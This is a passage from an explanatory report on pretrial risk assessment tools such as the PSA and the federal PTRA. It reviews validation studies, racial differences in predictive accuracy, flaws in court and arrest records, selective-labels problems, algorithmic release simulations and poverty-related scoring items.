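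The NCA scale had a milder problem. The researchers defined predictive bias as a difference in slope, and they reported no bias because the slopes did not differ significantly. But their tables show that Native American defendants had 18 percent higher odds of a new arrest than white defendants with the same NCA score. Under the stricter definition, which includes differences in intercept, the scale slightly understated Native American defendants' risk.

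### The same scales in New Mexico

Bernalillo County, which includes Albuquerque, uses the PSA only for felonies. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) examined 22,387 cases from July 2017 to June 2023. This table gives the study's AUCs.

| | Hispanic | White | Native American | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 10,170 | 7,169 | 1,782 | 1,690 |
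| FTA scale | 0.661 | 0.659 | 0.662 | 0.665 |
| NCA scale | 0.621 | 0.641 | 0.665 | 0.633 |
| Violence flag | 0.556 | 0.585 | 0.626 | 0.530 |

Here the FTA scale ranked Native American defendants as accurately as it ranked other groups, so the Pennington result does not hold for Native American defendants everywhere the PSA is used. The FTA scale's accuracy also varied less across groups than the NCA scale's, whereas in Pennington it varied more.

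The similar AUCs don't show that the tool was well calibrated, for the reason given in the invented example, although Severson and Ferguson took them as a sign that it was. Some of their other results suggest that it wasn't. After they adjusted for time in the community, time in jail, sex and several other factors, Native American defendants had 21 percent lower odds of a new arrest than Hispanic defendants with the same NCA score, and 36 percent higher odds of missing court than Hispanic defendants with the same FTA score. The NCA scale therefore overstated the arrest risk of Native American defendants relative to Hispanic defendants in Albuquerque, whereas it understated Native American defendants' risk in South Dakota. The difference in missed court dates is less certain, because without the adjustments the rates at each FTA score did not differ significantly by race.

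The violence flag predicted least accurately for Black defendants. Its AUC for them was 0.530, with a 99 percent confidence interval from 0.471 to 0.589, which includes 0.5, the value expected from guessing. White defendants who received the flag had nearly three times the odds of a new violent arrest as white defendants who did not. Among Black defendants, the flag was associated with only 37 percent higher odds, and that increase was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

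One problem with the yes-or-no flag is that it discards information from the full violence scale behind it. Severson and Ferguson suggested that judges might see the scale's score instead, but this would help only a little, because its AUC for Black defendants was 0.578, which is still weak.

### How often race changes the prediction

Ten PSA validations have tested whether the scores predict differently by race. The table combines the results for Pennington and Bernalillo with Zottola and colleagues' summary of eight earlier studies. "Yes" means the researchers found a statistically significant difference.

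| Place | FTA accuracy | NCA accuracy | FTA prediction differs by race | NCA prediction differs by race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | Good | Good | Yes | No |
| Lucas County, Ohio | Fair | Good | Yes | No |
| McLean County, Illinois | Good | Good | Yes | No |
| Kane County, Illinois | Good | Fair | Yes | Yes |
| Fulton County, Georgia | Fair | Good | Yes | Yes |
| Harris County, Texas | Disputed | Fair | No | Yes |
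| Thurston County, Washington | Good | Good | No | No |
| Pierce County, Washington | Fair | Fair | No | No |
| Pennington County, South Dakota | Poor | Fair | Yes | No |
| Bernalillo County, New Mexico | Good | Good | No | No |

The scores predicted missed court (FTA) differently by race in six of the ten places and new arrests (NCA) in three. Zottola and colleagues rate the Harris County FTA scale as good and attribute the racial difference there to the NCA scale. For the same study of more than 60,000 cases, APPR reports an FTA AUC of only 0.55, small and inconsistent racial differences on that scale, and no racial difference in predicting new arrests. If APPR's account is right, predictions differed by race in seven places for missed court and two for new arrests.

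The samples behind the table vary widely in size and period. The Kentucky paper, *Public safety assessment*, used 164,597 cases statewide. In Georgia, RTI's *Fulton County GA Validation and Predictive Bias Testing of the PSA* (2023) covered 20,209. The Access to Justice Lab's *Validation of the PSA in McLean County IL* (2020) used arrests from January 2016 to January 2020. For *Pierce County WA Validation and Predictive Bias Testing of the PSA* (2023), RTI retrospectively scored everyone booked into the jail in 2017 and 2018, 64 percent of whom were released. RTI also published a companion study, *Thurston County WA Validation and Predictive Bias Testing of the PSA* (2023).

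When accuracy differs by race, it is sometimes higher for white defendants and sometimes higher for people of color. Zottola and colleagues report that the FTA scale's accuracy was good for white defendants and fair for people of color in Kentucky and San Francisco (studied in Skog and Lacoe's 2021 *Validation of the PSA in San Francisco*). In Pierce County, it was poor for white defendants and fair for people of color.

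Sources can also disagree about whether the same regression shows racial bias. NAPSA's *Pretrial Assessments Bias and Disparities* (2024), a list from the national association of pretrial agencies, covers 17 validations of various tools. It marks Kentucky and Fulton County "No" for racial bias, although Zottola and colleagues report differential prediction in both. The Kentucky researchers found that FTA scores related differently to missed court for Black and white defendants, which the "No" does not show, but they concluded that this difference did not lead to disparate impact.

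Four of the NAPSA entries report a racial bias or disparity: one on San Francisco, two on Minnesota's tool, and one on Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The pattern therefore isn't confined to the PSA. The Allegheny finding applies to missed court dates but not to new arrests.

The best-known review of the field, *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021), is more favorable. It covers 11 studies of six tools that had appeared by December 2018. Accuracy was typically good to excellent, and generally similar across racial groups where the studies allowed a comparison. In three comparisons it was notably lower for defendants of color, though still fair to good. But nearly all of the PSA studies in the table appeared after the review's cutoff. The review also compares AUCs, which can be the same for two groups even when a given score corresponds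 to a different level of risk in each.

Two of its authors also wrote the Pennington report, so the later result is hard to dismiss as the work of opponents. In the meantime, Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021) defended the tools against calls to abolish them in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*. They argued that racial differences in accuracy run in both directions and that the fair comparison is with judges' unaided guesses, which have their own biases. The county results since then support the first point, but none of the validations tests the second because they don't measure the accuracy of judges' guesses.

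### The federal tool

The PTRA has been studied in large samples, but the evidence on its accuracy by race is limited. Cohen and colleagues studied 85,369 federal defendants who were assessed between November 2009 and September 2015 and later released. The AUC was 0.67 for missed court appearances and 0.68 for any new arrest. They reported that arrest rates rose with each risk category among white, Black and Hispanic defendants, and that the pattern was similar when they compared matched Black and white defendants.

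Checking that rates rise with risk category in every group is a weak test, because a tool could pass even if one group's arrest rate were twice the other's in every category. The matched comparison is stronger, but the article gives no AUCs or arrest rates by race. Its example also covers only arrests, so it offers little reassurance about missed court dates. A longer version, *Revalidation of the Federal PTRA* (2019), tests specifically for predictive bias, and NAPSA's list records no racial bias for the federal tool.

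*Revising the Pretrial Risk Assessment (PTRA)* (Valdez Hoffer and Lowenkamp, 2024), the newest federal validation, gives no results by race, though it cites earlier research that found pretrial tools generally about as accurate for one racial group as for another. Its sample of 114,827 released defendants, also used for the table of PTRA failure rates in the previous section, included 34,141 Black defendants, more than enough for a precise comparison. For the whole sample, the AUC had risen to 0.706 for missed court and was about the same as before, at 0.675, for any new arrest.

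Valdez Hoffer and Lowenkamp proposed two replacements for the current tool and described the three scales in the longer one as slightly more accurate than the current tool. That appears to be true for arrests but not for missed court appearances. The new 13-factor scale for missed appearances has an AUC of 0.68, lower than the current tool's 0.706.

The shorter revision would add items such as prior violent felony convictions and age at first arrest for a violent offense. Unequal policing can affect items like these, and therefore the score, so the revision should be tested by race before any change is made. There is still time to do this, because Valdez Hoffer and Lowenkamp present the revisions as examples of possible directions.

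### Why results vary from county to county

The PSA's overall accuracy in predicting missed court hearings ranges from poor in Pennington County to excellent in Los Angeles, even though both use the same nine factors and the same points. Much of the variation probably comes from how courts respond to absences. Under the PSA's definition, a missed hearing counts as a failure to appear only if the court issues a warrant or takes a similar step, so a county where judges often let a first absence pass will record fewer failures than one where they don't.

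The number of hearings can also affect how often defendants miss court. In March 2022 New Mexico's Supreme Court ordered regular status hearings for defendants who were not in custody. In Bernalillo County the missed-court rate rose from 19.7 percent before the pandemic to 29.7 percent during it and 33.5 percent afterwards, and Severson and Ferguson think the extra hearings were probably the main reason. The rate of new arrests did not change significantly. Defendants with an FTA score of three had more chances to miss a date in 2023 than those with the same score in 2018, though they were no less reliable.

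The FTA scale may be less consistent than the NCA scale across racial groups because missed-court rates depend on court practices. Defendants with the same score will have different missed-court rates if courts schedule more hearings in some kinds of cases or issue warrants more readily for some people. New arrests depend on policing, so Desmarais, Monahan and Austin want validation studies to use other outcomes too, such as convictions and defendants' own reports.

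Cases also differ in length, and a person released for only a week has little time to miss court or be rearrested, whatever the score. The Bernalillo researchers could adjust for this, but Pennington's data had no release dates. The defendants differ too, since one county's study covers only felony cases and the other's covers only people released on recognizance, most of them charged with misdemeanors.

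A factor that predicts well nationally may not do so locally. Being 22 or younger adds two NCA points everywhere, but in Bernalillo County it had no significant correlation with new arrests. Severson and Ferguson suggested that the state consider changing the age thresholds, reducing the points or dropping the item. A county that made any of these changes would no longer be using the standard PSA, because APPR forbids changes to the factors and their points.

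### What small groups do to the estimates

Many studies include too few people from some racial groups to measure how accurately the scores predict for them. Pennington's sample included 138 Black, 63 Hispanic and 35 Asian or Pacific Islander defendants, and the researchers left all of them out of the racial comparisons. Other studies combine everyone who isn't white into a single group, which can hide a problem that affects only part of it.

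Even a group of reasonable size becomes small once researchers divide it by score. Only about 115 Native American defendants in Pennington had an NCA score of one. Their new-arrest rate of 17 percent has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so the difference from the 12 percent rate for white defendants may be due to chance.

Estimates are less precise when the outcome is rare. Only about 108 of Bernalillo's 1,690 Black defendants had a new violent arrest. The confidence interval for the flag's AUC is more than twice as wide for Black defendants as for Hispanic defendants, and it overlaps the intervals of every other group. The flag may be useless for Black defendants or about as weak as it is for everyone else.

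A finding of no significant difference means less in a small study than in a large one. In Pennington, each point on the NCA scale raised the odds of a new arrest by an estimated 6 percent less for Native American defendants than for white defendants, but the data were consistent with anything from 14 percent less to 3 percent more. Kentucky's sample of 164,597 cases is so large that even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. Some of the disagreement between places in the table of ten may reflect sample size alone, so counting "yes" and "no" answers is a poor substitute for comparing the size of each gap.

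### Who carries out the studies

The federal courts have tested their own tool, the PTRA. Lowenkamp, who helped build it and worked for the office that runs it, was an author of the validations published in 2012, 2018, 2019 and 2024. At least the 2019 study appeared in an outside peer-reviewed journal.

The PSA has had more outside scrutiny. Of the 12 earlier validations that Zottola and colleagues list, two had an author, Lowenkamp, who helped develop the tool: the first Kentucky study (2013) and the Lucas County study (2020). Universities and research organizations carried out most of the others, though many of those researchers had some connection to the tool's promoters or users. APPR, which helps courts adopt the PSA, hosts the RTI and McLean County reports on its website. New Mexico's court administration commissioned both the Bernalillo study and the University of New Mexico Institute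 for Social Research's *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico* (2025).

The MacArthur Foundation, which did not create the PSA, paid for the Pennington study. One unfavorable result from a study with an outside funder is not enough to show that the other studies are biased, especially since studies by RTI and the Access to Justice Lab also found racial differences. There is a larger gap in the evidence on the federal system, because the PTRA's newest validation does not include a figure for how well the latest scores predict missed court appearances among Black defendants.

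## What court and arrest records leave out

Every accuracy figure in the previous section comes from comparing scores with court or police records. These records don't show why a person missed court, or whether someone the police arrested had committed a crime. They also don't show what people held in jail would have done if released. Errors in the records affect both the scores and the tests of their accuracy, because developers calculate scores from old missed hearings and charges and test them against new ones.

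### How courts count a missed date

Courts differ in what they record as a failure to appear (FTA). According to a Pretrial Justice Institute report quoted in Lauryn Gouldin's *Defining Flight Risk* (2018), some courts record an FTA as soon as a defendant misses a hearing. Others call the family, give the defendant another chance and record an FTA only if the judge eventually issues a warrant. In a survey that 112 of the 150 most populous counties answered, 69 percent said that staff contact absent defendants and urge them to come back.

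The PSA counts a failure to appear only if the court issued a warrant or took a similar step, which removes some of this variation. But it would still count people who arrive late if the judge has already issued a warrant. The Bail Project's *What a Judge Calls Risk, She Calls Routine* describes defendants who reach the courthouse later the same day and find that this has happened. The Bail Project campaigns against cash bail, and its account doesn't establish how often such cases occur.

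Most studies also record only whether a defendant missed any hearing during a case, so extra hearings, like those in Bernalillo County, make attendance look worse. Suppose every defendant has a 95 percent chance of attending any given hearing. Over three hearings, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.95³, or 14 percent. Over ten hearings, it is 40 percent. This measure also gives the same result for someone who missed one of ten hearings and someone who never came back.

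These differences carry over into later scores. A defendant who missed court because a bus broke down starts the next case with extra PSA points if the missed date was in a strict county, but not if it was in a forgiving one.

### Flight, hiding and forgetting

Judges and lawyers often use "flight risk" for any chance that a defendant will miss court. Gouldin reserves the term for people who leave the jurisdiction to escape prosecution, and calls this "true flight". Local absconders stay in the area but deliberately and persistently avoid the court. She calls all other missed appearances "low-cost nonappearance". These defendants forgot the date, fell ill, had no transport or childcare, could not leave work, misunderstood the process or feared a fine they could not pay. Finding them costs little, and a reminder may be enough to bring them to court.

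Federal statistics on felony defendants in large urban counties in 2009 suggest that true flight is rare. Of the defendants released before trial, 17 percent missed at least one hearing. Most of them came back within a year, and only 3 percent of all released defendants were still missing after that. Even this figure overstates flight, because the statistics count anyone missing for a year as a fugitive, including people who never left town.

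People facing the most serious charges were also the least likely to miss court. Five percent of released murder defendants did, compared with 28 percent of those accused of stealing a vehicle. Some of that difference must arise because judges release few murder defendants and presumably choose the ones they trust most. Still, the figures fit poorly with the idea that a high failure-to-appear rate means many people are running from long sentences.

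Gouldin objects that risk assessment tools put all of these people on one scale. A defendant with a chaotic life and no car may be very likely to miss a hearing but very unlikely to leave the county. A wealthy defendant with a passport may have a clean attendance record and a real reason to flee. The first defendant would have the higher FTA score on the PSA. A judge who reads that score as a measure of flight risk could jail someone who needed a ride to court, and would get no warning from it about the defendant with the passport.

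Her categories would be hard to build into a tool today because the line between hiding and low-cost nonappearance depends partly on motive, which courts rarely record. A tool would have to distinguish defendants who skip court to avoid the charge from those who skip it to keep a job. Courts could more easily record how long each person stayed away, which would at least distinguish people who missed a morning from people who were gone for a year. Short absences waste the time of judges, lawyers and witnesses, but that is a weak reason for holding someone in jail.

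A large number of warrants can also result from how a court operates. In Ferguson, Missouri, a city of 21,000, the Department of Justice found that 16,000 people had outstanding warrants, most of them for traffic offenses or city ordinance violations.

### When an arrest stands in for a crime

Arrest records are an imperfect measure of new criminal activity (NCA) because police never learn of many crimes, fail to solve many others and sometimes arrest people who did nothing. Unequal policing makes these errors more common for some racial groups than for others, so the errors can make the scores favor some groups as well as make them less accurate.

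Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white defendants are on release with the same NCA score, and police arrest 120 people in each group for a new offense. The score is calibrated across the two groups, because it corresponds to a 12 percent arrest rate in both. But if police caught 60 percent of the Black defendants who committed an offense and only 40 percent of the white defendants who did, then 200 Black defendants and 300 white defendants committed offenses. Researchers could not detect this difference in a validation study that relies on arrests.

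There is good evidence that police scrutinize some groups more than others. According to an analysis cited in *Fair and Effective Policing for Neighborhood Safety*, New York City's stop-and-frisk program led officers to stop and search innocent Black and Latino people at a disproportionately high rate. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) cites research on vehicle searches in Texas, where police paid extra attention to Black motorists but did not find contraband at a correspondingly higher rate. If officers search one group twice as often and find drugs in the same share of searches, that group will have twice as many drug arrests per person.

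The distortion is probably larger for minor offenses than for violent ones. Drug possession usually has no victim to report it, so the number of arrests depends on whom officers stop and search. Victims and witnesses more often report robberies and serious assaults, so those arrests depend less on where officers patrol. This is a reason to prefer tools that predict violent arrests, though such arrests are too rare to give precise results for small racial groups. Records of violence are also flawed, because victims who distrust the police may not call them, witnesses can identify the wrong person, and detectives may solve more cases in some neighborhoods than in others.

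Breaches of supervision rules measure crime even less directly. Arnold and colleagues cite a study of a reform that sharply reduced prison punishments for technical probation violations. The reform nearly eliminated the racial gap in imprisonment without significantly widening the gap in reoffending, which suggests that such violations predicted future crime less well for Black people than for white people. The federal Pretrial Risk Assessment (PTRA) has a similar weakness when researchers count revoked release as a failure.

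### The people whose outcomes nobody sees

Better record-keeping could fix some of these errors, but it cannot show what a jailed defendant would have done if released. This is the selective labels problem described in the first section. In an invented example, 100 defendants have the same FTA score, and 60 of them have a relative in the courtroom who promises to drive them to hearings. The judge can see this, but the tool does not record it.

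| | Relative in court | No relative in court | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Would miss court if released | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Released by the judge | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Released and missed court | 6 | 4 | 10 |

Of the 70 released defendants in the records, 10 missed court, or 14 percent. The true rate for people with this score is 22 percent. A county that relied on the records and released everyone with the score would have over 50 percent more absences than it expected.

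People who stay in jail because they are poor, and not because a judge saw something worrying, may be no riskier than those who are released. If they are less risky, records of released defendants will overstate the risk of defendants as a whole. If judges hold Black defendants to a stricter standard for release than white defendants, the records will understate risk by more for Black defendants, because those released were more carefully chosen.

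The number of missing outcomes is often large. In the bail data in *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017), judges released 69 percent of defendants on recognizance and set bail for 31 percent. Of those with bail set, 45 percent were released, so about 17 percent of all defendants stayed in jail and have no usable outcome. The overall failure-to-appear rate would be about 17 percentage points lower if all of them would have attended court than if none would have.

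Anyone who builds a tool must decide what to do with these cases. Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, tried five approaches on 90,732 Pennsylvania cases from 2016 to 2020:

- keep the recorded outcome, which is nearly always "appeared", because the jail brought the defendant to court
- assume that every detained defendant would have missed court
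- leave detained defendants out
- leave them out, but give more weight to released defendants who resemble them
- copy the outcome from the most similar released defendants

Each of three types of statistical model was trained with each approach, and the choice of approach changed the predictions more than the choice of model did. Giving more weight to released defendants who resembled the detained ones made almost no difference compared with leaving the detained ones out. This weighting would not help in the invented example either, because the data don't show which people had no relative in court.

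The data can't confirm that any of the five approaches is correct. The first two are useful as extremes, because if a conclusion holds under both, the missing outcomes don't undermine it. The Pennsylvania models were experiments, and all predicted weakly, but developers of tools used in practice face the same choice. The PTRA's developers left out detained defendants.

### What lenient judges reveal

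Judges in New York City rotate through shifts at the first hearing, so the judge a defendant faces depends mostly on when and where the arrest happened. Over time each judge sees a similar mix of people, but some judges release many more than others. Researchers can therefore use a lenient judge's cases to see how some of the people whom a strict judge would have jailed behave on release.

Suppose three judges each see 100 similar defendants. "Misconduct" here means missing court or a new arrest.

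| | Released | Misconduct | Rate among released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 70 | 14 | 20% |
| Middle judge | 80 | 20 | 25% |
| Lenient judge | 90 | 27 | 30% |

The share of released defendants who miss court or have a new arrest rises by five percentage points with every ten extra releases. If the pattern continues, it would reach 35 percent for a judge who released all 100 defendants. Eight of the last ten defendants released would then miss court or have a new arrest, a far higher rate than among the people the strict judge released.

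Arnold and colleagues applied this method to 595,186 New York City cases from November 2008 to November 2013, decided by 268 judges. They estimated that if judges had released everyone, 34.6 percent of white defendants and 43.6 percent of Black defendants would have missed court or been arrested again. Among the people judges did release, the rates were 26.9 percent for white defendants and 32.9 percent for Black defendants.

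The method assumes that judges affect misconduct only by releasing or detaining people. If lenient judges also order more supervision, the comparison mixes the effects of release and supervision. The method also relies on extending a line past the data, since no judge releases everyone. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth, 2025) reanalyzed the same New York data without extending a line. The same reasoning can be applied to the invented judges. The lenient judge saw 27 cases of misconduct and jailed ten people, so the total with everyone released must lie between 27 and 37. Each judge's cases give a range like this, and the true figure must fall within all of them.

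For New York, this gave ranges of 28.1 to 39.2 percent for white defendants and 32.3 to 43.5 percent for Black defendants. The ranges overlap, so without the extra assumption the data do not show that Black defendants would have had a higher misconduct rate. The earlier estimate for Black defendants is also at the very top of its range, which is a reason to treat it with some caution.

### Could an algorithm do better than New York's judges?

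In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published the best-known attempt to answer this question, also using New York City data. They trained a machine learning algorithm to predict which released defendants would fail to appear in court, then simulated using its predictions to decide whom to detain.

One of their tests uses only known outcomes. In the example with the invented judges, it would start with the 90 people the lenient judge released, whose behavior is on record, and count the ten the algorithm ranks as riskiest as jailed. That leaves 80 people on release, the same number as for the middle judge, so the two misconduct totals are comparable. If the total under the algorithm is below the middle judge's 20, the algorithm's ranking led to better release decisions than the middle judge's.

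Their larger simulation also released people whom judges had jailed, so they had to estimate how those people would have behaved from similar defendants who were released. They found that the algorithm could reduce the number of people in jail by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime, or reduce crime without jailing more people. In the main result, "crime" meant missing court, the risk that New York law required judges to consider, but simulated rates of every category of new crime, including violent crime, also fell. Nearly all of the benefit remained when the researchers limited how many people the algorithm could detain from each racial group, so the gains did not require wider racial gaps.

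A decision that looks like a mistake in the data may reflect a judge's own priorities or something the judge knew that was never recorded, as the UChicago Crime Lab (2024) notes in a reanalysis of the same cases. The economist Ashesh Rambachan developed a way to test whether any set of priorities, combined with accurate predictions, could explain a judge's pattern of releases. For at least 20 percent of New York City judges, none could, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. Those judges were making systematic errors that a good prediction could correct. The result supports Kleinberg and colleagues' basic claim, but most judges may still be better than the simulation implies.

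### The same misconduct, a different recommendation

To study the same court system, Arnold and colleagues built a similar algorithm that did not use race. They had it recommend release for 73 percent of defendants, the same share that judges released. Then they compared white and Black defendants with the same misconduct potential, meaning that both would commit misconduct if released or that neither would.

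Their measure of discrimination is an average of two gaps:

Δ = (1 − m)(a_w − a_b) + m(c_w − c_b)

Here m is the share of all defendants who would commit misconduct, a is the recommended release rate among those who would not, and c is the recommended release rate among those who would. The subscripts w and b mean white and Black. Nobody can observe which jailed defendants would have committed misconduct if released, but the formula uses only group averages, which come from comparing lenient and strict judges.

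The result was a gap of 7.9 percentage points in favor of white defendants. Their published estimates imply roughly these recommended release rates:

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct if released | 65% | 49% |
| Would not commit misconduct | 85% | 83% |

About four-fifths of the gap therefore comes from the top row, the defendants who would go on to miss court or have a new arrest. The algorithm was much more likely to recommend release for white defendants in this group than for Black defendants. Among defendants who would have attended court and had no new arrest, the racial difference was small and not statistically significant at this release rate. The measure does not settle whether being more lenient toward one group's defendants who would miss court or be rearrested is as unfair as jailing another group's defendants who would do neither, because that depends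 on the definition of fairness.

A simpler formula modeled on the PSA produced a gap of 6.7 points, so the finding does not depend on complicated software. Selective labels also mattered less than one might expect, since the same calculation for released defendants alone gave a figure only 1.2 points lower.

The records may matter more, because "misconduct" includes any new arrest. Two defendants who behave identically can have different misconduct potential if police watch one more closely. If arrests overstate Black defendants' offending, some of the difference that the method attributes to risk comes from policing, and the true gap is probably larger than 7.9 points.

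### How both results can hold

The two New York studies make different comparisons, which is why they seem to disagree about whether an algorithm would be good or bad for Black defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues compared an algorithm with judges by counting how many people from each group would be in jail. Arnold and colleagues compared how an algorithm treats white and Black defendants who would behave the same way. An algorithm could send fewer Black defendants to jail than judges do and still favor white defendants over Black defendants who would behave the same way.

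The algorithm's design also matters. Kleinberg and colleagues could limit detention by race and still preserve their gains, whereas Arnold and colleagues applied a single risk cutoff to everyone. With that cutoff, the algorithm recommended release for white defendants 10.4 percentage points more often than for Black defendants. Judges actually released 76.7 percent of white defendants and 69.5 percent of Black defendants, a smaller gap of 7.2 points.

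The judges also do somewhat better on the measure of equal treatment for equal misconduct. Kolesár and colleagues repeated the line-extending method for the judges' decisions and found a gap of 4.3 to 5.4 points, depending on the shape of the line. Their more cautious method gave a range of 4.0 to 8.2. So New York's judges discriminated by this measure, and an algorithm with no racial safeguard might well have discriminated more. Better predictions can reduce both jailing and racial gaps, but using them to reduce jailing doesn't automatically reduce the gaps.

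### What a corrected algorithm achieves

In a later paper, *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull traced the problem to its source and tried to remove it. They studied points-style formulas. The racial gap in such a formula's scores, among people with the same misconduct potential, is the sum

Δ = Γ₁β₁ + Γ₂β₂ + …

where β is the weight on a fact and Γ is how much more common that fact is among Black defendants than among white defendants with the same misconduct potential. Suppose a prior felony conviction adds eight percentage points to predicted risk, and Black defendants are ten percentage points more likely to have one than white defendants who would behave the same way. That item alone raises Black defendants' average score by 0.8 points.

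The researchers tested a formula that used 12 facts about charges and criminal history, like those many pretrial tools use. All 12 were distributed differently between white and Black defendants with the same misconduct potential, and nearly all raised Black defendants' scores. The total gap was 2.5 percentage points, in a model that predicted misconduct for about a third of defendants.

The correction subtracts the racial difference Γ from each fact before calculating the weights, which necessarily eliminates the average gap. The corrected formula also predicted better, with a mean squared error (the average squared difference between prediction and outcome) 12.1 percent lower than the conventional formula's.

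The researchers call this a rare "free lunch", but the gain in accuracy came from a separate change. They had also adjusted the formula to represent all defendants instead of only the released ones, which alone cut the error by about 12.5 percent. Removing the racial gap then made the formula slightly less accurate. A county could therefore make the first change and leave the racial gap in place, though that is hard to justify when removing the gap reduces accuracy so little. The estimate of accuracy for jailed defendants also relies on extrapolating the trend across judges.

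Counties without rotating judges might still be able to use the racial correction. When the researchers built the corrected formula from released defendants alone, the remaining gap was small and not statistically significant.

The method has two limits that better statistics won't remove. It assumes that recorded misconduct is accurate, so it can't correct for unequal policing in the arrests it is used to predict. It also adjusts a defendant's score according to race, and Arnold and colleagues describe its legal standing as unclear because using race explicitly risks liability, as do the unequal effects of a conventional formula.

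### A simulation for the federal courts

The most favorable result on racial disparity comes from the federal system. In *Racial Disparity in Federal Pretrial Detention Recommendations* (2024), Lowenkamp, Skeem and Montoya report a simulation by Montoya and colleagues that replaced current federal decisions with a release policy based on the PTRA. In the simulation, detention fell by 39 percent for Black defendants and by 27.3 percent for white defendants.

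These reductions are relative to each group's own starting rate. Black detention would fall to 61 percent of its current level and white detention to 72.7 percent, which would lower the ratio of Black to white detention rates by about 16 percent. If Black defendants were 1.2 times as likely as white defendants to be in jail at the start, the two groups' detention rates would end up almost equal.

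This simulation is weaker evidence than the New York studies. The article gives the result in one sentence and cites an unpublished manuscript, with no account of which scores would lead to release or how the researchers estimated the behavior of people now in jail. The cutoff matters because any policy that releases many more people will reduce detention for both groups. Lowenkamp, one of the manuscript's three authors, helped build the PTRA. The simulation also assumes the policy decides each case, but federal judges can ignore the score.

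## How poverty enters the scores

Poverty can raise a defendant's score directly, through points for having no job, no settled address or no phone. It can also raise the score indirectly, because people who have no car or cannot leave work are more likely to miss hearings, and people who cannot pay bail are more likely to be convicted. A developer can delete the direct items, but the indirect effect remains as long as the tool counts past missed hearings and convictions.

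### Kentucky's points for a home and an income

Before Kentucky adopted the PSA, it used a 12-question tool with both kinds of item. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) lists the tool's point values for March 2011 to June 2013.

| Question | Points if yes | Points if no |
|---|---|---|
| Verified local address, and in the area for the past 12 months | 0 | 2 |
| Verified sufficient means of support | 0 | 1 |
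| Current charge is a Class A, B or C felony | 1 | 0 |
| New charge while another case is pending | 7 | 0 |
| Active warrant for missing court, or an earlier missed hearing in a felony or misdemeanor case | 2 | 0 |
| Earlier missed hearing for a criminal traffic violation | 1 | 0 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | 2 | 0 |
| Prior felony conviction | 1 | 0 |
| Prior violent crime conviction | 1 | 0 |
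| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 | 0 |
| Prior conviction for felony escape | 3 | 0 |
| On probation or parole for a felony | 1 | 0 |

A total of 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Pretrial officers told judges the risk level but not the total.

A defendant with a pending case (7 points), one earlier missed hearing (2) and one misdemeanor conviction (2) scores 11, which is moderate risk. A second defendant with the same record but no verified year-long local address (2) and no verified means of support (1) scores 14, which is high risk. Kentucky's 2011 law recommended release without money bail only for low and moderate risk, so the second defendant would have lost the recommendation solely because of housing and income.

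The two defendants would get identical PSA scores. If both are over 22 and missed the hearing within the past two years, each scores four for missed court and four for new arrests.

The two economic items account for only three of Kentucky's 24 points, and they change a defendant's risk level only if the other points fall just below a cutoff. Together they move a defendant with three to five other points from low to moderate risk, and one with 11 to 13 from moderate to high.

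The support item was also easier to satisfy than it sounds. A part-time job, full-time study, retirement, disability benefits or living with a supportive relative all counted as means of support, so a low-paid worker got no point. The address item was harder to satisfy. According to Albright, at least five people, reached through the defendant's cell phone, had to confirm the address and the year of residence. Someone who had moved to the area eight months earlier, or a long-term resident whose friends didn't answer the phone, got the same two points as someone sleeping outside.

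An earlier version of the tool gave one point for each of these items, plus one if nobody would promise to come to court with the defendant or sign a bond. The same record scored 10 points in that version, and the three extra points again made the defendant high risk, which then began at 13. The 2011 revision dropped that question about references but moved its point to the address item.

### Colorado's points for phones and rent

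Economic items counted for much more in the Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool (CPAT), which 25 of the state's 64 counties were using by October 2017. *Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool Validation Project* (Terranova and Ward, 2020) lists its 12 items. A defendant with neither a home phone nor a cell phone got five points, one who neither owned nor rented a home got four, and one who did not contribute to housing payments got nine. These add up to 18 of the 82 possible points, which was the minimum for Category 2 of four. A homeless person with no phone was therefore placed in Category 2 even on a first arrest.

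The tool also scored a missing answer on these items as an unfavorable one. Staff added the nine points if they could not find out whether a defendant paid rent, but added none if they could not find out whether the defendant had been to jail.

Reformers have long argued that such items measure poverty more than risk, according to *New study finds Colorado pretrial tool widens racial disparities in jails*. In Colorado, they measured both poverty and risk. When Terranova and Ward re-estimated the weights on cases from 2015 and 2016, not contributing to housing payments added nine percentage points to the chance of a missed hearing or new arrest. An active warrant also added nine points, a pending case two and a past prison sentence one. The items tied to poverty were therefore some of the better ones in the tool, but the tool as a whole predicted poorly, with an AUC of 0.58 for the two outcomes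 combined.

Even an item that predicts well can be a poor reason to jail someone. For example, a person without a phone may miss court only because nobody could tell them the date had changed.

### How poverty affects a record

Money bail can lead to a criminal record for people who can't afford to pay it. McKay (2025) notes in *Who decides?* that people in jail are more likely to plead guilty, and that a guilty plea adds points to their risk score the next time police arrest them.

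Suppose police arrest two 30-year-olds with clean records for the same theft, and the judge sets the same bail for both. One pays it, goes home and contests the case until prosecutors drop it. The other cannot pay, stays in jail, and pleads guilty to a misdemeanor to end the wait, receiving a 30-day jail sentence. If both are arrested again, the PSA rates the first person 1 for risk of missing court and 1 for risk of a new arrest. The conviction and jail sentence raise the second person's scores to 2 and 3, even though finances are not a factor in the PSA.

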